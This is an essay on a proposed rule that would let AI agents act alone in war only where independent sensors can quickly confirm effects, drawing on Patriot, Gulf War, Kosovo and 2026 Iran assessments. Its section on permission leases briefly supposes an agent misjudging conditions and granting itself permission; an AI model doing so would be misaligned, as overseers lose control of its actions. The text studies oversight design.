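In early 1991 Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel, and crews of the American Patriot system tried to shoot them down. On 15 February President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot factory that the system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. The US Army soon gave Congress a similar figure, 45 of 47.

The Army later lowered its estimate to about 80% success in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, and in April 1992 to about 70% and 40%. An Army general told Congress that "intercepted", in the president's figure, meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths. The figure of 41 out of 42 was close to a tool receipt, because it recorded only that the interceptors had launched and arrived in the right area.

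The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the evidence in September 1992. The Army had high confidence that Patriot had destroyed the warhead in about 25% of engagements. The auditors found the strongest evidence of a kill, such as Scud debris or radar data showing debris after a Patriot exploded nearby, in only about 9%. Patriot could have destroyed a higher share of Scuds than that, but the auditors concluded that the data could not establish how well it had performed.

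Much of the evidence came from the Patriot batteries themselves, which was part of the problem. Their equipment could register a probable kill when an interceptor's fuse went off near a Scud, even if the explosion was too far away to destroy the warhead. Scattered wreckage on the ground did not prove a hit either, because the modified Scuds tended to break up on their own as they re-entered the atmosphere.

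Theodore Postol and George Lewis, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used television news footage, which was independent of the Patriot batteries. They followed the glowing Scuds and the Patriots' fireballs frame by frame and, where they could, looked for the explosion as the Scud hit the ground. In many clips the fireball appeared hundreds of metres from the Scud, which kept falling. Postol told Congress in April 1992 that the true interception rate could be much lower than 10%, and possibly zero.

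Patriot's defenders, including its manufacturer Raytheon and the physicist Peter Zimmerman, replied that news cameras were too slow for this work. A Scud moving at two kilometres a second travels about 67 metres between frames at 30 frames a second. A fireball that appears behind the missile may therefore have gone off right beside it. They also objected that a flat picture does not show depth.

The objection about frame speed could account for small gaps, but not for gaps of several hundred metres. The objection about depth counts against Patriot, because viewing two objects from the ground can make them look closer together than they are but never farther apart, so the gap in the picture is the smallest the real gap could have been. A panel of physicists led by Jeremiah Sullivan reviewed the dispute in 1999 and found that the objections did not overturn the video analysis, which contradicted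 the Army's success rates. The footage can't be used to calculate a success rate for the whole war, because news crews filmed only some of the engagements.

Whatever Patriot's true interception rate was, the original tally was almost useless to a commander as confirmation. Even if Patriot destroyed half of the 42 Scuds, which is generous given the later reviews, the tally counted 20 of its 21 misses (95%) as interceptions.

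The news cameras were much more independent and cost the Army nothing, but the analysis of their footage came a year after the war, far too late for a crew deciding whether to fire again. A sensor is useful under the rule only if it meets all three conditions.

### How missile defence assesses a kill

Missile-defence engineers have since worked on sensors that could support kill assessment during the battle. The U.S. Army Space and Missile Defense Command's fact sheet *Kill Assessment Program* defines kill assessment as judging remotely and in real time whether an engagement destroyed the threat, and shoot-look-shoot depends on that judgement being reliable.

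Many modern interceptors destroy a warhead by colliding with it, whereas the Patriots of 1991 carried an explosive charge. Erlandson, Taylor and colleagues write in *Development of Kill Assessment Technology for Space-Based Applications* (2010) that the two objects meet at speeds ranging from one to more than ten kilometres a second. A typical collision involves 100 million to 2 billion joules, roughly the energy of 24 to 480 kilograms of TNT. The objects mostly break apart at the low end, while at the high end shock waves vaporise much of the material.

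The interceptor passes through the target within a few hundred millionths of a second. Material jetting out from the point of impact gives off an intense flash that often peaks within a thousandth of a second. A cloud of hot debris then spreads outwards. As its radiating surface grows, the cloud becomes brighter even though the particles are cooling. Once the cloud is thin enough to see through, further growth adds no more light, so the brightness peaks again, usually 10 to 50 thousandths of a second after the impact, and then fades. In daylight it doesn't fade completely, because the particles scatter sunlight.

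Sensors can measure the brightness and spread of the cloud, which help analysts estimate how much energy and mass the collision involved. The cloud's spectrum, meaning how its light divides among wavelengths, gives clues to the materials in the target and so to the type of warhead. Erlandson and colleagues helped build a spectrograph for this purpose and attached it to a 1.6-metre telescope on a mountain in Hawaii, where it recorded several missile tests.

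These details matter because an interceptor can hit its target without destroying it. According to Mostly Missile Defense (2013), the Pentagon's testing office scored a 2006 test of an American long-range interceptor as "a hit but not a kill" because the interceptor had struck only a glancing blow. Erlandson and colleagues therefore want kill assessment to establish whether the interceptor hit the intended object, what kind of payload that object carried and whether the payload is still dangerous. For a chemical or biological warhead, the answer may depend on very small debris, which is hard for radar to measure at the distances involved.

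The light arrives almost at once, but it is hard to interpret quickly. In the Army's programme, analysts took 48 hours to produce a first report on a flight test and 90 days to produce a detailed one. Those were engineering studies, and a system in service would need software to assess the collision in seconds. Such software depends on models of collisions. Erlandson and colleagues report that their fast model gives good results for cases similar to past flight tests, but that the properties of the debris particles, which produce most of the light, are largely unknown. The software might therefore misinterpret the light from an enemy warhead built from unfamiliar materials.

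The United States put sensors of this kind into orbit. In a law for fiscal year 2014, Congress directed the Missile Defense Agency to improve kill assessment for the long-range interceptors that protect American territory, with an initial capability by the end of 2019. The result was the Space-based Kill Assessment system (SKA). The agency's budget document *Ballistic Missile Defense System Space Programs* (2019) describes it as a network of small infrared sensors, each on a different commercial satellite. Each sensor contains three detectors that record the energy signature of the impact, according to *Our Contribution*, a web page by Johns Hopkins APL, which developed the sensors.

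SKA was meant to observe the collision from outside the interceptor and the radars that guide it. A fault in a radar's track would not affect an orbiting infrared detector's record of the flash, provided the detector was pointing at the right place. SKA was less independent on the ground, because the agency planned to send its data over the missile-defence system's own communications lines, and a failure there could cut off SKA's data along with the rest of the system's.

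By the end of fiscal 2019 the agency had delivered all the sensors for checks in orbit, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. Inside Defense later reported that the Pentagon had formally adopted SKA and supplied an early version to US Northern Command, which defends American territory, with a fully operational version planned for 2022.

The agency then sought to cancel SKA in its fiscal 2026 budget request in favour of higher priorities, such as the Golden Dome missile shield, as Machi reported in *MDA Cancels Space-based Kill Assessment in ‘26 Budget Request*. When Collins described the agency's sensors to Congress in April 2026, he did not mention SKA and credited hit assessment to the Long Range Discrimination Radar. Two prototype satellites due for launch in 2029 will track missiles throughout their flight and distinguish dangerous objects from harmless ones.

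SKA was not expensive by the standards of missile defence. The Missile Defense Agency requested $26 million for it in fiscal 2020, about 2% of the $1.16 billion requested for the long-range interceptor programme that SKA was meant to help. The proposed cancellation suggests that the competition Diehl and Sloan described extends to budgets, and that confirmation can lose funding even when it is fairly cheap. A military that adopted the confirmation rule would have to protect its sensor budget, because each cut would reduce the number of actions its agents could take alone.

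### Deceiving the sensors

A sensor can work perfectly and still record evidence the enemy has planted. A decoy draws fire and leaves a convincing wreck, so the attacker counts a kill that never happened. Painted or staged damage protects a real target, because an attacker who believes it is destroyed won't strike it again.

In August 2022 *The Washington Post* reported that Ukraine had built wooden replicas of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, as decoys. Russian drones spotted the decoys and passed their positions to ships carrying cruise missiles. Ukrainian officials told the newspaper the decoys had drawn at least ten cruise missiles within a few weeks. The United States had sent 16 real launchers by then, and an American diplomat said Russia had claimed to hit more launchers than the United States had sent.

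Ukrainian officials had an obvious interest in a high figure, and Russia may have inflated its claims for propaganda without believing them. Even so, a decoy could still defeat confirmation by camera. A drone sent to inspect the strike would find burnt wreckage of about the right shape at the right coordinates, and it would report a kill even if its camera had its own data link and image-recognition software.

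During the Second World War, German intelligence sent Eddie Chapman to sabotage the de Havilland aircraft factory at Hatfield, but Chapman was working for the British security service, MI5. On the night of 29 January 1943, camouflage specialists covered parts of the factory's power plant and scattered rubble to make the plant look wrecked from the air. Chapman radioed that the attack had succeeded, and MI5 arranged a newspaper report of an explosion. German intelligence believed the story, but the agent's message, the press report and the visible damage all came from MI5.

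The best defence is probably a sensor that measures something expensive for the enemy to fake. A wooden launcher will burn, but it has no rockets to explode. A power plant with painted-on damage may still give off heat that an infrared camera could detect. In missile defence, hitting a light decoy releases less energy than hitting a heavy warhead at the same speed, and the spectrum may also differ. The enemy can add heaters or explosives to its decoys, but each addition makes them more expensive.

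The 10% rate of false kill reports in the earlier example might come from trials with ordinary targets, but an enemy who understands the sensor can use deception to push it much higher. A better trial would give engineers the agent's exact criteria for "destroyed", a modest budget and a week to fool it. If they can build a convincing wreck for less than the price of the missile, the enemy can probably afford to do the same.

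## Which actions the rule would admit and which it would exclude

The six actions in the table show roughly which actions the rule would admit and which it would exclude. The delays are estimates for a well-equipped force, and each verdict assumes that whoever authorised the class of actions named the intended effect beforehand.

| Action | Observable sign | Delay | Likely false report | Verdict |
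|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a missile close to a ship | The missile breaks up or hits the sea | A second or two | The gun's radar loses the missile and counts a kill | Admit, if a sensor outside the gun confirms |
| Drone strike on a vehicle on an open road, with a second camera overhead | The vehicle burns or stops for good | About a minute | The vehicle was a decoy, or is scorched but can still drive | Admit |
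| Bombing a buried site | A crater or a collapsed entrance | Minutes for the surface, months or more for the rooms below | Analysts treat a direct hit as destruction | Exclude |
| Jamming | A drone crashes or veers off; a radio network may show nothing | Seconds to never | The drone turned away for another reason | Admit against drones in plain view, otherwise exclude |
| Cyberattack | A public server stops responding; most other effects are hidden | Seconds to months | The enemy shut the server down or moved to another one | Exclude, apart from simple attacks on public servers |
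| Order to move supplies | Someone at the destination counts the crates | Hours or days | The database lists a missing load as delivered | Admit for routine stock, exclude for urgent loads |

### A gun that assesses its own kills

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles that have got past their other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it has been in service since 1980 and searches for targets, tracks them, fires and assesses kills by itself. The confirmation rule would cover an AI agent in charge of a similar gun, but not Phalanx itself, because its function is fixed.

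Kill assessment has to be quick here because Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about 21 seconds of firing. Each second spent shooting at wreckage wastes 75 rounds that the ship may need for the next missile.

The Phalanx gun is weakest on the requirement that confirmation be independent. An older fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, describes the gun as combining functions "usually performed by separate, independent systems", including kill assessment. If the gun's radar registered a reflection from the waves as a missile, the same radar might then register a kill when the reflection disappeared. A warship carries other radars and cameras, so an independent check should cost little.

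A second sensor still wouldn't show whether the gun had fired at the right target. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* recounts how a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* mistakenly shot down an American A-6E attack aircraft during a naval exercise in June 1996. A camera pointed at the aircraft would have correctly confirmed that the gun had shot it down.

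### Moving supplies

The supply order is the least violent of the six, but it takes much longer to confirm than a strike on a truck. If an agent sends out 40 truckloads a day and each takes two days to arrive, about 80 loads are unconfirmed at any moment. That is tolerable for blankets, since a depot can send back a wrong delivery, but not for artillery shells if the battery will run out tomorrow. Because the rule sorts actions by how easily someone can check them, not by how much harm they do, it can let an agent destroy a truck and its crew unsupervised while requiring an officer to approve a delivery of shells.

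The check also has to come from the destination. A delivery record in the same database that the agent uses to issue orders is little better than a tool receipt. Healey's *Cyber Effects in Warfare* cites a US Senate inquiry which found that unclassified systems handle over 90% of the American military's deployment and distribution transactions. An enemy who broke into such a system might divert a load and mark it as delivered, but a soldier counting crates at the destination would notice that it was missing.

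### Physical and "soft" kills

Jamming shows why physical destruction is easier to confirm than other effects. In their model of air defence, Atkinson and Kress rule out false kill reports and assume that the defender always recognises when an interceptor has destroyed a threat. For "soft" measures, such as jamming and directed-energy weapons, they allow for missed kills, in which the threat is already harmless but the defender believes it is still dangerous. They suggest that missed kills become less likely with time, because a drone that has lost its guidance will eventually stray from its expected path.

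A defender may not have that time. Suppose jamming disables 50 of 100 incoming drones, but only 20 of the 50 have visibly gone off course when the defender has to decide whether to shoot. If it fires one interceptor at each of the other 80, it wastes 30 on drones that are already harmless. At $2 million each, the lowest price Atkinson and Kress quote, those 30 interceptors cost $60 million.

False kill reports are the more dangerous error for an agent restricted by this rule, and the assumption that they never happen seems doubtful for jamming. A jammed drone that turns away may be following a preset route home, or it may recover its link a minute later and come back.

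In July 2019, the American assault ship *Boxer* used a jamming device against two Iranian drones over the Strait of Hormuz. According to Air Force Times (2019), US Central Command said that one had crashed into the sea but that it could not confirm that the other was destroyed, while Iran denied losing any. The American commander in the region nevertheless said he believed the ship had "successfully engaged" both, according to Chappell (2019). The phrase is ambiguous in the same way as "intercepted" in the Patriot tally. Under the rule, the first drone would count as a confirmed effect, while the second would still await confirmation.

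The problem is worse for effects on people's beliefs and decisions. Chojnacki and Harrell, in *Assessing Non-Kinetic Effects in Support of Military Operations*, write that the effects of cyber and information operations may take days, weeks or months to appear, often too late for the decisions that depend on them. The same sign can also have several causes. One example in American doctrine treats a fall in anti-government rallies as evidence that people have come to support their elected leaders, but rallies may also decline because the police have frightened protesters, the opposition has switched to less visible tactics, or the season has changed. According to Chojnacki and Harrell, the doctrine has no set procedure for choosing between such explanations, no clear method for combining the evidence, and no shared vocabulary for stating analysts' confidence.

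Chojnacki and Harrell recommend analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed for the CIA. Analysts list the possible explanations, mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. They apply it to the breakdown of Georgian government communications during the Russian invasion of 2008. Of six pieces of evidence, none counts against cyberattacks as the cause, two count against a disorganised government and four against poor infrastructure.

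This method is sensible for analysts, but it wouldn't bring cyberattacks within the rule. Chojnacki and Harrell applied it years after the war, when they already knew the outcome. The markings also depend on judgement, and some are surprising. In a second case, the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia, they mark the collapse of Armenia's defensive lines as inconsistent with the explanation that Armenia collapsed because of its battlefield losses. Analysts could argue about that for weeks, but an agent waiting to take its next action needs an answer much sooner.

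### Operation Glowing Symphony

The most detailed public evidence on measuring a military cyberattack comes from Operation Glowing Symphony, which US Cyber Command launched against the Islamic State's online propaganda in November 2016. The command called it its most complex offensive operation up to that point. The command's internal assessments of the operation are now public, though heavily redacted.

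The command used measures of performance, which track whether its own teams carried out their tasks, and measures of effectiveness, which track whether the enemy's behaviour or capability changed. In a briefing dated 14 November, U.S. Cyber Command (2016) rated task execution "green", meaning successful, with only one indicator at amber. The briefer left out effectiveness because the command was still collecting data and intelligence on it. The command therefore had roughly the same information that an AI agent gets from tool receipts, which confirm that actions were carried out but not what effect they had.

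The later *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* again rated execution green. It found that the operation had used up the Islamic State's time and resources and disrupted its media work, but it called the full impact difficult to assess. It recommended that future operations have measurable criteria for effectiveness, chosen to suit the intelligence about the enemy likely to be available.

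Lack of preparation can't explain all of this, because the same document records that American intelligence agencies knew the plan well in advance and had arranged to gauge the operation's impact. Even so, the Washington Times (2020) reported that the command's overall 30-day and 120-day assessments both concluded that the operation had "successfully contested ISIL in the information domain". It is hard to think of an attack on a propaganda network that wouldn't "contest" it, so the verdict would be of little use to a program deciding whether to let an agent continue.

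Outside evidence is somewhat more encouraging. The National Security Archive (2018) compared the documents with research from George Washington University that showed a sizeable fall in the Islamic State's output. The archive treated this as grounds for only a partial, preliminary judgement of success. The offensive to retake Mosul, with which the command had coordinated the operation, is an obvious alternative explanation, because a group losing a city has fewer people and places from which to publish.

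The redacted passages may contain better evidence about particular accounts and servers. Some narrow effects of a cyberattack are also easy to confirm. If an agent's task is to take a public website offline, a computer on a separate network can try to load the site every few seconds. But many useful attacks work only if they stay hidden. Healey describes an Israeli air raid on Syria in which Israel apparently used a cyber capability that stopped Syrian air-defence screens from showing the incoming aircraft. An attacker can't tell from outside whether this kind of attack has worked, so the pilots have to find out by flying into range.

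### Visible hits with unknown results

The effects of physical strikes are also hard to confirm when the target is underground. On 22 June 2025 the United States attacked three Iranian nuclear sites, using fourteen 30,000-pound bombs. Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?* recounts that President Trump announced within hours that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, although no formal damage assessment yet existed. The White House press secretary later argued that everyone knew what happened when such bombs landed perfectly on their targets. An AI agent would make much the same inference if it recorded a target as destroyed because the strike had been reported as executed.

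The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, was less sure. According to The Week (2025), its early assessment was that the uranium-enrichment centrifuges were largely intact, that Iran had moved at least some of its highly enriched uranium before the attack, and that the strikes had set the programme back by a few months at most. Just Security reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cited CIA and foreign reports that put the setback at years. The dispute was about the damage underground, not whether the bombs had hit.

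It was still unresolved nine months later. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in March 2026 that some equipment had probably survived and that its condition would be known only when inspectors returned (The Washington Times, 2026). The location of about 900 pounds of highly enriched uranium was also uncertain. A strike of this kind fails the rule if it is intended to destroy what is inside.

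A commander could get round this by naming a more modest effect, such as "tunnel entrance collapsed", which a satellite or drone can confirm. But the enemy can dig the entrance out again. *Construction Of Iran's "Eagle 44" Underground Airbase Hasn't Stopped Despite War* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) describes satellite images of a bombed Iranian airbase where workers had cleared wreckage and begun new construction. An authorisation for strikes on entrances would therefore need to state how long the effect has to last, and somebody would have to keep checking that it does.

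### "Struck", "damaged" and "destroyed"

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 raised the same question on a much larger scale. By late March, American forces had struck more than 9,000 targets. Brad Bowman, a former US Army officer at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told The Washington Times that it was important to distinguish targets "struck" from those "damaged" or "destroyed", because the enemy can repair damage, sometimes quickly. The attacker can count only the targets struck from its own records.

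American intelligence separated the missiles it knew were destroyed from those it was less sure about. *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed* (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reported that after about a month the United States was certain it had destroyed roughly a third of Iran's missiles. Another third was probably damaged or buried in tunnels. A Pentagon official pointed instead to a fall of about 90% in Iranian missile and drone attacks. That was a real military result, but it didn't show how many missiles were left, because Iranian crews could have been hiding, saving their missiles or digging them out.

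President Trump announced a ceasefire on 7 April. In May, classified assessments suggested that Iran still had about 70% of its pre-war missiles and had rebuilt 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to Small Wars Journal's *Intel Suggests Iran's Missiles Aren't Gone* (2026). The Pentagon disputed reports that it had overstated the damage, as the Washington Examiner's *Iran deja vu* (2026) noted.

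If the leaked figures are right, Iran had lost about 30% of its missiles, close to the third that American intelligence had confirmed in March. Most of the missiles in the "damaged or buried" group were apparently usable again or never out of action. Counting them as destroyed would have doubled the true figure. The two estimates may not cover the same weapons, and Iran may have built new ones in between, so the match could be partly luck. The match still supports a strict reading of the rule, under which an agent's software would treat "probably damaged" as unconfirmed.

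### Why the type of weapon cannot settle the matter

The rule would permit classes of action rather than particular weapons, because whether a strike's effects can be confirmed depends on where and when it takes place. A permanent label for each weapon, with small drones permitted and deep-penetrating bombs forbidden, would be simpler but would ignore those conditions. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, told The Washington Times that an MQ-9 Reaper drone can circle a building and establish whether it is mostly intact. The newspaper added that this works only with complete control of the air, which the United States had over large parts of Iran but not over others. The rule could therefore allow a strike in one province and exclude a strike with the same bomb on the same kind of building in the next.

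*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes two Israeli weapons whose autonomy already depends on more than their design. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that can recognise targets with a camera. Its manufacturer lets the user's policy determine whether the bomb may attack something else when it can't find its assigned target. The Harpy circles an area in search of enemy radar signals, dives on the source, and abandons the attack if the signal stops. On a clear day, an observer with a camera drone nearby could see whether a Harpy had wrecked the radar. Under thick cloud, the observer might know only that the radar had gone silent, which is weak evidence that it was wrecked.

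A permission would therefore have to list conditions as well as a weapon and a target. For the strike on the truck, these might be a second drone overhead, a clear view of the road and a working data link. Suppose the drone is in place 80% of the time, the view is clear 70% of the time and the link works 90% of the time. If the three are unrelated, all of them hold about half the time, and a human has to approve each strike the rest of the time.

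### Switching permissions off

The law of war already contains a similar idea. Sari notes that under the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, being on an approved target list does not by itself justify an attack. The intelligence must remain current until the attack takes place, and the Norwegian manual requires soldiers to identify a person again after losing sight of them. These duties apply to the target before an attack, and the confirmation rule would need a comparable duty for the sensors that check the result.

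An officer can't watch every data link, so software would have to do most of the work of turning the agent's permission to act on and off. One workable design is a short lease, in which a program separate from the agent checks the listed conditions and, if they all hold, permits the agent to act for 30 seconds. The program then checks again and renews the lease or lets it lapse. Each weapon keeps its own clock, so an enemy can't extend an old permission by jamming the link. The program can withdraw permission by itself, but after a long interruption only an officer can restore it.

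If the camera fails at a random moment during a 30-second lease, the agent keeps its permission for another 15 seconds on average, which is enough time for a quarter of an action at 60 actions an hour. Fifty drones acting at that pace would take about 12 unsupervised actions between them. A two-second lease would reduce this to fewer than one, but any interruption longer than two seconds could then halt all fifty.

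The program could also fail to notice that a sensor has stopped working. A camera that keeps sending its last good picture may appear to be working, and the program would go on renewing the lease. Having the camera regularly look at something whose state is known, such as a friendly vehicle that has just moved, would partly guard against this. Letting the agent itself report whether the conditions hold is also risky. If it mistakes a tree-lined track for an open road, it will give itself a permission that doesn't apply. The program should therefore take the location and the weather from other sources.

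Sometimes the agent will fire under a valid lease, but the sensor will be lost before it can confirm the result. The program should count that strike as outstanding and keep the agent from striking the same target again until another sensor arrives. Otherwise, the agent would be guessing whether the first strike worked.

The most serious difficulty is that an enemy will deliberately attack the sensors. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that Iran hit radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at American bases in five countries during the 2026 war. AP's *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026) found that the strikes had concentrated on early-warning systems first. Cancian recommended MQ-9 Reapers for checking damage, but the United States lost 24 of them, at about $30 million each, according to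 a Congressional Research Service count in The American Legion (2026).

Permissions would therefore tend to lapse together near the start of an attack, when officers have the least time to approve actions one by one. A ship might lose the camera that confirms its gun's kills while missiles are still incoming. Its captain would be strongly tempted to override the program and let the gun keep firing, and few people would blame them. But a commander running short of officers in the third week of a bombing campaign could use the same override, and the program would treat both cases the same unless someone had written the difference into the permission beforehand.

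## The objection that humans cannot confirm the excluded actions either

Under the confirmation rule, an officer has to decide on every action whose effects are hard to confirm. But the officer may be no better placed than an AI agent to learn what those actions did. The objection runs as follows:

1. The rule denies an agent autonomy where sensors cannot confirm effects quickly, because its errors would go unnoticed.
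2. An officer who takes the same action relies on the same sensors, so the officer's errors would go unnoticed too.
3. If unnoticed errors are a good enough reason to forbid an action, the rule should forbid it to officers as well.
4. If they are not, the rule treats the same ignorance differently depending on who acts, and its supporters need another reason for doing so.

Humans also approve military actions whose effects they cannot confirm quickly, such as the 2025 strikes on Iran's buried nuclear sites. Nine months later, inspectors still did not know how much of the equipment had survived. They would have faced the same uncertainty if an AI agent had ordered the strikes.

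Supporters of the rule could accept step 3 and bar everyone from the excluded actions, but this would rule out most cyberattacks, much jamming and any strike meant to destroy the inside of a bunker. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that commanders who abstain when they could act do not stay innocent, because they accept harm they could have foreseen and avoided. This argument would apply to a commander who leaves an underground missile factory running because nobody could confirm the damage from a strike.

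Supporters could instead reject step 2 if people were good at working out what had happened from poor evidence. Since at least 1941, armed forces have been collecting evidence on how well people do this.

### How well people have assessed damage

In the summer of 1941, British bombers attacked Germany mostly at night, and their crews reported whether they had attacked the target. David Butt, a civil servant working for Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, compared these reports with more than 600 photographs the bombers took while dropping their bombs in June and July. Of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking the target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over French ports but one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon.

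A circle with a five-mile radius covers about 79 square miles, so even the successes in the Butt Report could include bombs that fell in open fields. Senior air force officers disputed Butt's statistics, though it is hard to see how a sampling error could explain such a wide gap. The crews had little reason to doubt their own accounts, since they had navigated in the dark, seen fires roughly where they expected them and concluded that they had bombed the target. Their reports were about as reliable as an agent's log entry of "fuel truck destroyed", and the cameras were the independent sensor.

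During the 1991 Gulf War, some assessments were wrong in the other direction. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American-led forces, wanted air strikes to put at least half of Iraq's armour out of action before he began a ground offensive. Masterson, in *Using Assessment to Achieve Predictive Battlespace Awareness*, compares the estimates of 23 February, the day before the offensive, with one that experts made after the war:

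| Source of the estimate | Tanks out of action | Armoured personnel carriers out of action | Artillery out of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff and Central Command | 39% | 32% | 47% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 16% | 13% | 20% |
| Central Intelligence Agency | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| Experts after the war | 48% | 30% | 60% |

The CIA's figure for tanks was a quarter of the postwar figure, and its figure for artillery was less than a seventh. Central Command came much closer and slightly overestimated the losses of personnel carriers. The postwar figures are also estimates, but errors in them could not explain why the wartime figures differ so much. A commander who relied on the CIA would have thought the bombing had barely begun to work, while one who relied on Central Command would have thought it was most of the way to its goal.

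During NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, pilots attacked Serbian vehicles and guns in Kosovo, usually from above 15,000 feet. The estimates of what they had hit fell after the war:

| | Pentagon's claim, June 1999 | NATO's review, September 1999 | Destroyed equipment found on the ground, according to *Newsweek* in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 |
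| Artillery and mortars | 450 | 389 | 20 |

NATO's reviewers compared the pilots' reports with cockpit video, satellite pictures and findings on the ground, and accepted 974 of 1,955 reported hits on vehicles and weapons of all kinds. *Newsweek* took its much lower figures from an unpublished US Air Force report, and the Pentagon stood by NATO's review. The count of wrecks is a minimum, because Serbian forces could have towed damaged vehicles away or repaired them. But for both tank figures to be right, they would have to have done this with 79 tanks. Even if the review is correct, it accepted only about half of the pilots' reports.

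These cases and the 1991 dispute over Patriot interceptors suggest that a commander cannot correct wartime claims by applying a standard discount. Dividing by three would have made the British crews' claims roughly right (by Butt's generous test) but the CIA's estimates much less accurate.

Diehl and Sloan describe a test programme that the Pentagon set up in August 2000 to find out why damage assessment works so badly. The Pentagon had called the assessments of the 1991 war "slow and inadequate" in its report to Congress. The team modelled existing procedures and then ran joint tests over three years, mainly during the 2002 and 2003 rounds of the large exercise in Korea. It also collected data from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Observers watched the main headquarters while software recorded the traffic between their systems.

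Besides the posting delays and the heavy reliance on images, the team found that the armed forces kept sending untrained staff to assess damage, both in the exercises and in the two wars. They had already had this problem in 1991 and in Kosovo. Assessors in the air operations centre weren't using the software that showed last-minute changes of target, so they could waste surveillance flights on targets that were no longer valid. Information about a single strike could be spread across several unconnected databases. Diehl and Sloan conclude that the armed forces' approach to damage assessment is at fault, and that assessment will improve if they fix it. The programme looked mainly at how information moved, so its findings explain late and missing assessments better than false ones.

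None of this shows that people assess damage worse than an AI agent would, since nobody gave an agent the same evidence. Sensors have also improved since 1999, but the excluded actions are by definition those for which current sensors are too slow, expensive or easy to fool. Step 2 of the objection still looks sound, so supporters of the rule need to find some other difference between an officer and an agent.

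### An officer acts more slowly

The most obvious difference is pace. If errors occur at random and nobody learns of them until a report arrives, then on average

undetected errors outstanding = actions a day × error rate × delay in days.

An officer who takes five actions a day, gets 2% of them wrong and waits three days for reports on their effects would have an average of 0.3 undetected errors at any moment. An agent that takes 500 actions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, with the same delay, would have 15. The agent would have half the officer's error rate but fifty times as many undetected errors.

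A three-day delay is realistic. According to Masterson, assessing what a strike did to the enemy's ability to operate has historically taken 24 to 48 hours, and assessing its effect on a whole target system can take days or weeks. Meanwhile, others may act on the false results, for example by sending aircraft past an air-defence site that is still working.

This is a good reason to stop the agent from taking 500 actions a day, but it is a poor reason to prefer officers, because a military can slow an agent down:

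| Who acts | Actions a day | Error rate | Undetected errors outstanding | Unconfirmed actions outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 5 | 2% | 0.3 | 15 |
| Agent at full speed | 500 | 1% | 15 | 1,500 |
| Agent limited to 10 a day | 10 | 1% | 0.3 | 30 |
| A hundred officers | 500 | 2% | 30 | 1,500 |

At ten actions a day, the agent takes twice as many actions as the officer and leaves no more undetected errors. If a war requires 500 actions a day, a hundred officers would leave twice as many undetected errors as the agent would.

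However, the agent's advantage depends on the assumed error rates, and error rates are hardest to measure where reports are late or missing. The Butt Report suggests that the British air force would have greatly underestimated its own error rate. A cautious military could ignore the error rates and limit the number of unconfirmed actions instead. If it allowed the agent 15, the same as the officer, the agent could take only five actions a day. This stricter limit also protects against a lasting fault, such as converting coordinates incorrectly, which could make all 1,500 of the fast agent's unconfirmed actions wrong.

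### Copies of one model make the same mistake

A hundred copies of one model might all make the same mistake at once, which a hundred officers usually would not. Suppose a hundred units each face the same unusual kind of target, and each has a 1% chance of misidentifying it. If their errors are independent, one unit will be wrong on average, and the chance that ten or more will be wrong is less than one in ten million. If they all run the same model, and it either always or never identifies this kind of target correctly, there is a 99% chance that none will be wrong and a 1% chance that all hundred will be. The average is the same, but a commander who could cope with one mistaken strike might not be able to cope with a hundred.

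Slow confirmation makes this worse, because all hundred may have fired before anyone learns of the first mistake.

A military could reduce the danger by using several models. With four unrelated models in 25 units each, a single fault would affect 25 units instead of 100, though the chance that at least one model fails would rise from 1% to about 4%. However, models with unrelated errors are hard to find. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

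People also make the same mistakes when they rely on the same information. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says that the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 appears to have resulted from faulty historical data. It attributes this to human failures in checking intelligence, although it says AI tools almost certainly played some part in preparing the strike. Any number of officers could have approved that target independently if they had all trusted the same record.

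Shared software now adds to this, because officers who approve suggestions from one platform may not correct its errors independently. Their mistakes could then be nearly as uniform as those of a copied model. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a video described by ABC17 News that the entire department was using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir. Eight or nine systems had previously done the same work. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven in the 2026 war against Iran.

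### A person can be held responsible

An officer can explain a decision to investigators and go to prison for a reckless one. This may make officers more careful, and it gives victims someone to hold to account. But questioning people doesn't reveal effects they never saw. After raids in 1941, many British bomber crews sincerely told intelligence officers that they had attacked targets they had actually missed by miles.

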